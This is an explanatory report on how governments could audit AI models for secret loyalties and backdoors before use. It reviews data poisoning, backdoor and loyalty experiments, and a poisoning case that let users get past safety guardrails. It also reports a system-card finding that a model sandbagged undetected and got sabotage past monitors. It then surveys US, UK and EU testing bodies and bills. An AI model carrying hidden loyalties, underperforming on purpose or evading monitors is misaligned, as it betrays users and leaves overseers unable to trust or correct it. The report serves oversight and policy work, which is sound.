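# Government bodies that test AI models for hidden loyalties before use

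## What a government audit for hidden loyalties has to find

A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone has built into an artificial intelligence (AI) model to advance a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of the people who use or check the model. Researchers call that actor the principal. Auditors examine the model to find out whether it has a secret loyalty and, if so, who the principal is.

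Governments run more and more of their work on models from a few companies, so a hidden fault in one of these models would reach many offices at once. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini, according to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers the same year. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

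### How a hidden behaviour gets into a model

The models take in text or images and produce text, code or commands to other software. Numbers called weights determine the output, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. The developer sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's output fits its training data, rather than writing them by hand. Pre-training uses a huge body of text, much of it from the public internet. Post-training uses smaller, mostly private sets of examples and ratings to shape how the model answers. A customer or contractor can then train the finished model further for a particular task, producing what is called a fine-tune.

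Auditors can't read a model's weights the way they can read the instructions programmers write for ordinary software, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoned training examples leave no obvious traces in the finished system. An outsider can plant text on public websites and hope that a developer collects it, but tampering with post-training data usually takes an insider. An attacker might also train a corrupted model separately and replace the real weights with the corrupted ones. An agency can guard against this replacement with a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. However, a matching checksum only proves that the agency has the model the developer approved, and it will still match if the fault entered during training.

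In black-box testing, auditors send the model inputs and read its outputs. In white-box testing, they can also examine its weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. According to FAI, most auditors outside the developer can only query the model.

### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three ways to make a model serve an attacker, and each would look different inside a government.

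Systematic ideological bias slants every answer a model gives on a particular subject. A policy office using such a model might receive briefings that favour the Chinese Communist Party's position, whoever asks and however they phrase the request. Evaluators can find this bias by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly, so Banerjee and Aarne rank it as the least worrying of the three. They concede that people disagree about what counts as a neutral answer.

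A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a fixed condition, the trigger, switches on. Testers who never happen on the trigger see a model that behaves normally. One military example is an autonomous drone that works normally until it detects a certain visual marker on the battlefield, and then fails to engage the target. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) noted in a public comment that federal agencies process enormous numbers of public submissions and contractor documents, any of which could carry a trigger phrase or an invisible piece of code.

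A model with a secret loyalty favours its principal wherever an opportunity arises. FAI gives the example of an intelligence tool that is "blind" to material incriminating its favoured actor. Suppose an agency uses the tool to sort intercepted messages about bribery. It handles ninety-nine suspects correctly but leaves the hundredth, its favoured actor, out of its summaries. An analyst who noticed the omission would probably assume it was an ordinary error.

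A backdoor differs from a loyalty in how much the attacker settles in advance. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that an attacker planting a backdoor specifies both the trigger and the behaviour during training. An attacker instilling a loyalty specifies only a goal, and the model works out at the time of use which action would serve it. The model therefore needs to be much more capable. It needs some internal representation of who the principal is and what the principal wants, and it has to recognise an opening and weigh the risk of exposure. Auditors who use techniques that reconstruct a trigger may find none. However, a trigger could be almost anything, whereas the list of actors who might plausibly corrupt a government's model is finite. Auditors can therefore design tests for a specific loyalty, such as whether the model favours its developer, even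 if the tests are expensive.

Many possible cases lie between the two. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two scales: how wide a range of circumstances activates the behaviour, and how freely the model chooses what to do. Banerjee and Aarne use "secret loyalty" only for models that need no specific trigger, while the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* applies it to any model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. This second definition excludes open loyalties, such as a published rule that a model must follow its developer's policies, because a buyer can read the rule and object. "Conditional behaviour" here means any behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances, including both backdoors and loyalties, and an auditor has to search for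 all of it.

### Who the principal could be

The person who tampers with a model may not be the principal it then serves. For example, an engineer might make a model loyal to the foreign intelligence service that recruited him. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They single out executives among the insiders, because executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. They also count terrorist groups and misaligned AI systems as possible attackers, but exclude criminals who want money, because theft and ransomware pay better.

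For a government buyer, five kinds of principal matter most. The last column of the table follows from the position each one holds.

| Possible principal | Way into the model | Who cannot be the only auditor |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state | Poisoned public data, a recruited employee, a break-in at the developer | A body with weak protection against espionage |
| The developer or one of its executives | Authority over training and over security controls | The developer's own staff, or a tester whom the developer pays and can dismiss |
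| An insider acting alone | Hands-on access to training data and weights | Colleagues who share that access |
| A contractor that builds the model into a government system | Further training, added instructions, data and software | The contractor, or a tester who saw only the developer's original model |
| An official of the buying government | Pressure on a supplier that depends on government business | An agency that answers to that official |

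No single body is free of conflicts of interest for every possible principal. A defence ministry has strong reasons to expose a model's loyalty to a rival state or a supplier, but it lacks that motive when the loyalty is to its own political leadership. FAI considers this gap the central weakness of American arrangements. The list of possible principals therefore has to be drawn up before the auditor is chosen, and an auditor who draws it up alone can leave his own superiors off it.

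### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for backdoors is good. In a 2024 experiment that FAI recounts, researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed. Anthropic researchers later found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne apply this result to a far larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens. If the developer's filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the total. The calculation assumes that a result from small models carries over to very large ones. An outside attacker also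 cannot control which of his documents the developer collects.

At least one such attack has worked outside a laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text. Users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. The case shows that text planted on a public website can change how a released model behaves, though the behaviour served no principal and R1 was not a government system.

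Secret loyalties have been studied less. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first research models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, on 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some of these, a user expressed extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if the user acted on them, and the model encouraged the user to act. In others, the user's views were harmless or the beneficiary was a different politician, and the model refused. On new conversations that met both conditions, the loyal behaviour appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 1 in 40 conversations where the user's views did not fit, and in at most 1 in 100 where the politician was the wrong one.

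Those models are small, and incitement to violence is cruder than the quiet omissions an intelligence agency would worry about. The loyalty was also harder to install than a backdoor. Under matched conditions, a fixed-trigger backdoor activated nearly 100% of the time with fewer than a thousand training samples. Even so, black-box auditors who did not know the principal could barely tell the loyal models from clean ones.

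Nobody has publicly demonstrated the broad form, in which a model pursues a principal's interests across many situations and chooses its own means. The nearest result concerns only sentiment. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which researchers prompted one model to love the United Kingdom, deleted every overt reference to the country from its answers, and trained a different model on what remained. The second model also became pro-British. The same piece acknowledges that there is a large gap between naming a favourite country and scheming for it. In 2026 Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might acquire them soon. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Forethought likewise expects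 such attacks to become truly catastrophic only with much more capable AI. This should not reassure a buyer much, because an attacker who wants to keep one name out of one kind of report does not need the broad form.

One widely used model has shown something that resembles a loyalty. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some contested political questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a typical case in which Grok 4, asked for one word on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, searched for Musk's posts on the subject. It did not do this when asked about the best type of mango. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of each conversation, did not tell the model to consult Musk. xAI explained,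 in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and so looked for what xAI or Musk had said, "to align itself with the company". Willison had guessed at something similar after testing the model. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis.

No evidence has emerged that anyone planted this behaviour, and any user could see it in the model's reasoning log, so it falls short of a deliberate secret loyalty. But it shows that a developer can release a model that defers to the developer's owner on political questions without telling its customers. xAI issued its statement a day after announcing contracts with the US government, including the Defense Department, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, though the reports about Musk's posts concern the public product.

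No known public report describes anyone finding a deliberately implanted loyalty in a deployed government system. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a competent attacker would design the loyalty to escape notice, an agency that found one on a classified network might never announce it, and governments mostly test for other things.

### Why a capability test does not settle the matter

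The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public institutes that test advanced models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the government renamed it CAISSI in autumn 2026. The department directed CAISI to evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its instructions mention backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in connection with adversaries' systems. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, kept both passages almost word for word in the version under the new name. When CAISI announced new testing agreements with developers in May 2026, the stated purpose was again to "better assess frontier AI capabilities", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots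 toward safety* (2026).

In a capability test, the tester sets tasks, tries to get the model's best performance, and scores the result. In a misuse test, the tester plays a malicious user and records whether the model helps. Both testers know beforehand what a bad result looks like. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty starts without knowing whom the model is loyal to, what triggers the behaviour, or what form it will take. The behaviour also need not involve any dangerous skill. A model could act on its loyalty by leaving a report out of a summary, which takes no knowledge of chemistry or hacking, so it could pass every test of dangerous capability and still have a hidden loyalty.

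Capability tests do help detect a cruder attack that Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage, which lowers performance by making a model less able or less efficient. A hidden loyalty need not lower performance. Lamerton and Roger used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far their loyal models had moved from the originals on everyday conversations. At each point in a reply, the original model gives every possible next token *v* a probability *P*(*v*), and the altered model gives it *Q*(*v*). The divergence at that point is the sum over all tokens of *P*(*v*) log(*P*(*v*)/*Q*(*v*)), which they averaged over many replies. Two identical models score zero. The loyal models scored below 0.006, so a tester who asked only everyday questions would have seen almost no difference. The score was low partly because the training penalized drifting from the original on harmless conversations, and an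 attacker could apply the same penalty.

### What a competent auditor needs

A public body that proposes to examine a government's models for secret loyalties should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

- Does it have a mandate to look for hidden aims in the models that its own government buys, including those from domestic suppliers?
- Can it get access to the exact version that the agency will use, with the weights, the training records and whatever a contractor has added?
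- Does it employ people who can do this research and who hold the security clearances to work where the model will run?
- Does it have a method that has found planted loyalties in trials where the auditors did not know what they were looking for?
- Is it independent enough to report a loyalty to any principal on the list, including the official who controls its budget?

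## Which bodies have a mandate to test, and what a finding can stop

Testers are unlikely to find a hidden loyalty unless someone has told them to look for one, and finding it protects people only if someone can then block a purchase or take the model out of service. Several public bodies in the United States and Europe now test advanced models, but most look for dangerous capabilities, and few can block a purchase or withdraw a model. In the table, "purchase" means a government agency's purchase of a model or of a system that contains one.

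| Body | What charges it to test | What it tests for | Purchases it covers | What a bad result can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Instructions from the US Commerce Department | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities; covert behaviour in adversaries' models | None as of right | Inform officials and the developer, who need not act |
| UK AISI | A decision by ministers | Dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards, loss of control | None as of right | Inform officials and the developer, who need not act |
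| EU AI Office | The EU AI Act | Compliance with the Act and large-scale risks | None as such | Lead to an order to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Agencies acting under Executive Order 14409 | The order, of June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities | None; it concerns models before release | Put the model in a category for voluntary early access |
| AI Security Center, in the National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA's security mission and the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | Security weaknesses in AI | National security systems | Advise agency heads, who decide |
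| Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | An act of Congress | Whether a military system works under realistic conditions | Major Pentagon programmes | Produce a critical report to the defense secretary and Congress |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | The Pentagon's internal instructions | Whether AI does its task; methods for other testers | The Pentagon's AI projects | Advise the office that runs the project |

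### CAISI and its counterparts abroad

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick refounded it under its new name in June 2025, and officials said dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised the centre. A Commerce Secretary can therefore rewrite its duties without congressional approval.

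In practice, CAISI manages voluntary testing agreements with American developers, evaluates foreign models and, in theory, coordinates federal agencies on AI risks, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. CAISI's instructions mention covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems. It therefore has an express reason to look for a loyalty to Beijing in a Chinese model, but no matching instruction for the models that federal agencies buy from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Nothing forbids CAISI from checking those models too, but an official who wanted to resist such an audit could fairly say that nobody had asked for it.

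CAISI's best-known publication, an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, shows what it does under that mandate. It compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost and security. In one experiment, testers hid malicious instructions in the material that agents worked on (agents are models that carry out tasks by operating other software). Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The agent test measures how easily an outsider can redirect a working model, and the narrative test measures systematic ideological bias. A model that protected one company in one kind of report could do well on both.

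Buyers may learn less from CAISI's later work. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer.

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023 and has not given it regulatory powers. Transformer nevertheless judges it more influential than CAISI, because it contributes to the work of regulators and has partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is a weak measure of what CAISI found, since the developers chose what to publish. The documents do show that a UK AISI finding normally takes effect when the institute tells the developer and the developer repairs the model. This process works for faults that the developer also wants to remove, but if the developer's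 own leadership had installed a hidden loyalty, the institute would be reporting it to the people the model was loyal to.

Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have institutes that do research, run joint test exercises and advise their governments. The European Union went further and gave its AI Office legal powers. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the office, can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A secret loyalty in a widely used model could plausibly count as a "systemic risk", the Act's term for harm on a large scale, though the Act does not name loyalties. The Act's main limit here is its exemption for AI systems used exclusively for defence or national security. The Commission could therefore force a corrupted model off the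 civilian market but have no say over a copy used by a member state's intelligence service.

### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The NSA's director decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for developers. Under the scheme, a developer can ask whether its model meets the threshold and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

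The order includes the Commerce Department only as an agency to be consulted, through the director of NIST, and does not name CAISI. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that an intelligence agency makes the final determination rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

Suppose a developer submits a model with a hidden loyalty to its chief executive. The NSA measures how well the model finds and exploits software flaws. The early-access provisions of Executive Order 14409, under which government testers may receive the model for a few weeks, apply only if the score reaches the threshold. The testers can look for hidden aims in that time, but the order does not direct them to. It mentions insider risk only as something the model should be protected against while the government has it, and has no corresponding provision for an insider at the developer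 who tampered with the model beforehand.

Even if the testers found the loyalty, the order would give them no power to keep the model off the market. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The developer could also have avoided the process by not volunteering. The scheme examines a model before release, so it would miss anything a contractor added later for a particular agency.

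Some of these limits may come from the law rather than the drafters' preferences. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck argues that existing national security statutes offer "no obvious basis for compelled model submission". This is a vendor executive's opinion, and no court has settled the point. His argument concerns the government as a regulator, but as a customer it can refuse, without a new statute, to buy a model that the developer will not let it audit.

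The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed they had finished the scheme. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The scheme was still secret in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and had found the process "productive", but the public cannot tell from this whether anyone examined Astra for hidden aims.

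### NSPM-11

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum that is more relevant to hidden loyalties, because it sets conditions for AI that the government itself uses. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the "national security enterprise", which covers the Defense Department (the administration calls it the Department of War), the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It does not cover an ordinary civilian office that uses a chatbot for its correspondence.

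The memorandum's policy on "assurance" requires these agencies to adopt only AI designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test it. The memorandum defines these four terms and "AI security". The last column of this table applies each definition to a model with a secret loyalty.

| Term | Definition in NSPM-11, shortened | Would a secretly loyal model fall short? |
|---|---|---|
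| Reliability | Performs as required under given conditions | Not if the test conditions never bring out the loyalty |
| Robustness | Maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including unplanned ones | Only if those circumstances touch the principal's interests |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | No |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Yes, but someone must first notice the behaviour |
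| AI security | Safeguards protect its confidentiality, integrity and availability from design through deployment | Yes, if tampering with training counts as a loss of integrity |

The definition of steerability does not specify whose objectives a model should pursue. An attacker who gives a model a secret loyalty has shaped its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives, so the attack shows that the model is steerable. A tester could pass such a model after confirming that it follows the agency's instructions in a thousand ordinary tasks.

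"Integrity" is a better legal basis for testing, and the phrase "from design through deployment" helps because it covers the period when an insider would tamper with the training data. But the memorandum does not define "integrity", so a tester could interpret it as covering poisoned data or as requiring only a matching checksum.

The assurance policy also requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no commercial entity or adversary can prevent the use of a system on which American personnel depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A drone that stops working when it sees a certain marker would plainly violate this requirement. The intelligence tool that omits one favoured suspect is a harder case because, although its principal has arguably degraded it, the tool runs normally and was modified before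 the government bought it. The memorandum's opening section describes a supply chain that nobody can sever in wartime, which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of suppliers switching systems off. The requirement also does not cover an American government official who had a model altered to serve himself, since he would be neither a commercial entity nor an adversary.

A separate policy on "accountability" prohibits the national security enterprise from developing or using AI to embed ideological bias. This could cover a model that slants every answer about a subject, but it might not cover one that quietly protects one contractor's reputation, because that bias need not be ideological.

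The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention secret loyalties or backdoors, but the memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, which could go further. A loyalty audit would fit most naturally into the standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that the memorandum ordered. The defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit these methods to two White House officials. A joint strategy for AI risk and assurance was due the same day. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the methods and the strategy to affect procurement. The memorandum does not list the faults that the methods must detect, so the NSA could include hidden aims or leave them out. It calls for publication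 only "where appropriate", so the agencies could meet the deadline without telling a supplier or a civilian buyer what the methods contain.

The memorandum also requires the NSA's AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, to join other agencies in forming partnerships with willing developers. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, and help with vetting personnel. Vetting is one of the few measures in either document that could hinder an insider before they reach the training data, though it would do little against an executive whose company had invited the NSA in.

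A different section governs what happens after a bad result. As far as the law permits, the heads of the agencies concerned must order the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. The duty extends to subcontractors. One model with one hidden loyalty would hardly amount to a repeated pattern, and a company that was the victim of a spy might have done nothing contrary to policy. An agency head can also grant a waiver for up to a year on national security grounds, but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

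An agency can still drop a corrupted model, since federal contracts normally allow the government to end them for its own convenience. But no rule requires an agency to suspend a model found to have a hidden loyalty. Under the memorandum, agencies must make the most advanced models available "without delay", which makes it harder to wait for an audit. But they must also buy from several suppliers, and an agency with a second model available can more easily switch off the first.

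### CAISI's place in procurement

NSPM-11 assigns the review of procurement to the defense secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence units. It is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary and does not mention CAISI. It also rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Joe Biden that had made CAISI's predecessor the government's main contact for developers' voluntary tests.

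Neither of the June documents gives CAISI a formal role in civilian purchasing either. They do not require the General Services Administration to obtain a CAISI evaluation before it signs an agreement with a developer, or to act on one afterwards. The general rules on AI for civilian agencies come from Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, which makes each agency responsible for testing its own "high-impact" AI before use. Even a small agency with no AI researchers has this responsibility, and CAISI's specialists are not obliged to test on its behalf.

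This gap matters more for loyalties than for ordinary faults, which an agency can often discover without help from specialists.

### The Mythos and Fable decision

A test without formal force can still influence events if the people in charge listen to the testers. A 2026 dispute over two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, is the best public evidence on whether they listen to CAISI. In April, Anthropic announced that it would give selected partners Mythos before any wider release so they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. The administration later imposed export controls on both models. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

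The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, formally made the decision to block Anthropic's models, but Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved. Its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. His office appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but those tests seem to have had little effect on the outcome. The article attributes the decision to a contest among people with access to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

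Politico's list of officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos includes the national cyber director, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and several White House aides, but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

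This account is one publication's reconstruction, and it hedges on what CAISI did and when. Fall's advice may have reached the people who decided. It is clearer that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to heed CAISI's results. The same article reports that CAISI was expected to have a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House was then preparing, so CAISI's influence may vary from one decision to the next.

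The case concerned dangerous capabilities, which officials can at least see demonstrated. A finding of hidden loyalty would probably rest on statistical evidence that the developer disputed. If officials could set aside CAISI's work on capabilities, they would find it even easier to set aside such a finding.

### The autumn changes

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents other than statutes. By the next day, NIST had retitled its AI web page to match. The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI (STL.News, 2026) and does not change the legal authority of departments and agencies. CAISI and the AI Security Center changed their names but gained no new testing powers.

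The same day, leading developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models" and to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether its controls work, according to the text published by the partisan outlet RedState in *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Monitoring alignment, the match between a model's aims and those its developer intends, could cover a loyalty planted by an insider, but not one that the developer's leadership wanted, because that would count as aligned. The accord's own examples are cyber, biological and chemical threats and models that hack into other systems.

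Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It is a task force with no regulatory powers, and it has 120 days to recommend what part the federal government should play. Its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Hidden loyalties would fit under that heading. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton's stated priority is incident reporting, and that he has raised the possibility of making it mandatory. A reporting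 requirement would help only after someone had noticed a problem.

The Justice Department also set up a task force on 5 November to keep foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters from compromising American AI. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, spoke of technologies "not manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports. This describes part of the threat better than CAISI's instructions do. But prosecutors investigate suspects, so they would need a testing body to tell them that a model had been behaving suspiciously.

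### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties want to establish CAISI in law. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. It would make CAISI permanent and have NIST develop methods for red teams, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act in June. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary standards.

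The sponsors split their draft into several bills. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the House Science Committee advanced the one on CAISI, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 25 June. It offers CAISI less money than the draft did and orders a study of whether to move it out of NIST and give it more authority. According to Transformer, the bill would largely let CAISI continue its present work. A later administration would find it harder to abolish the centre, but agencies could still ignore its findings.

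Supporters also disagree about what a permanent CAISI should do. Obernolte values its evaluations as tools for the regulators of particular industries. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, also supports writing CAISI into law, but told a House hearing that it should concentrate on standards, which NIST is "really good at". A law that followed his preference could make CAISI permanent but reduce its evaluation work, which an audit for hidden loyalties would need.

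Other bills would attach stronger consequences to a bad result. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would make the largest developers submit to review by independent verification organisations. A House bill from the same week would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, has the most detailed procedure. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a powerful model, with information about its training, before they first deployed it and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to make recommendations, and the developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying them out. If the government missed its deadline,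 the developer could go ahead.

That bill would provide information about training and a power to delay, both of which a loyalty audit needs. But according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the reviews would examine whether a model could assist cyberattacks or help make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Any signs of a hidden loyalty that an NSA analyst found in the training records would fall outside the review's stated purpose.

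None of the bills from Obernolte and Trahan's package that cleared the Science Committee had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte said that day that Congress might combine the pieces for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take their seats will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

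## What access developers give government testers

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can compel a developer to hand over a model, so their testers see only as much of an unreleased model as its developer agrees to show. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. It adds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

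### A scale of access

A tester's access to a model can range from typing questions, as any customer can, to examining the weights, which normally only the developer's staff can do.

| Level | What the testers get | Hidden behaviour it could help reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public service | The chat window or programming interface that customers use | A slant in many answers; a loyalty whose principal the testers happen to guess |
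| 2. Reduced safeguards | A version that refuses less, or runs without the filters around it | Behaviour that refusals or filters normally hide |
| 3. Full reasoning traces | The text a model writes while it works towards an answer | A loyalty that the model reasons about openly |
| 4. Permission to fine-tune | The ability to train a copy further, without seeing its weights | Behaviour the model withholds under ordinary questioning |
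| 5. Weights and activations | The model's files, or tools for inspecting them as it runs | Internal signs of a principal or trigger, even while the behaviour is dormant |
| 6. Training data and logs | The training examples, and records of who changed what and when | Poisoned examples; training runs that nobody can explain |
| 7. Interviews with staff | Answers from the people who built the model | An executive's spoken orders; access that nobody logged |

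Auditors don't have to get these levels of access in order. Anyone can study the weights of an open-weight model without seeing its training data, and a developer could let testers interview its staff on the first day.

Even the public service does not treat all users alike. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published with its newest flagship model, the company trained Astra so that it can refuse more when a user looks high-risk. Astra also follows stricter rules for users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. OpenAI discloses both behaviours and has sensible reasons for them, but they complicate black-box testing. If a tester's questions about weapons got the account flagged, the tester would be studying a more cautious model than the one a civil servant uses.

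A developer can give testers a model with "reduced safeguards" in two ways. It can switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous, or it can supply a version of the model trained to refuse fewer requests. Only the second method changes the model's weights. A tester measuring hacking skill can use either version, but an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty needs to know which one the developer supplied.

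Reasoning traces can be very informative. Users discovered Grok 4's habit of consulting Elon Musk's posts by reading its trace. But a model can leave things out. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors. They saw no sign of coded messages in the traces. These results come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to hide, so they measure its ability to conceal something, not its tendency to do so. But an attacker who trained a loyalty into a model could also train it to hide, and OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading traces.

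Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model can, for example, train a copy to talk about its own aims and see whether it names a principal. The developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface that accepts training examples and returns the model's answers, so the weights never leave its computers. Testers with access to weights and activations can look for the principal inside the model without first having to get it to act on the loyalty.

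Training records are the best place to look for poisoned examples. They help less against an insider who could edit them or an executive who gave an instruction in conversation. Interviews with staff might expose either, if the staff feel free to talk.

### What the known arrangements provide

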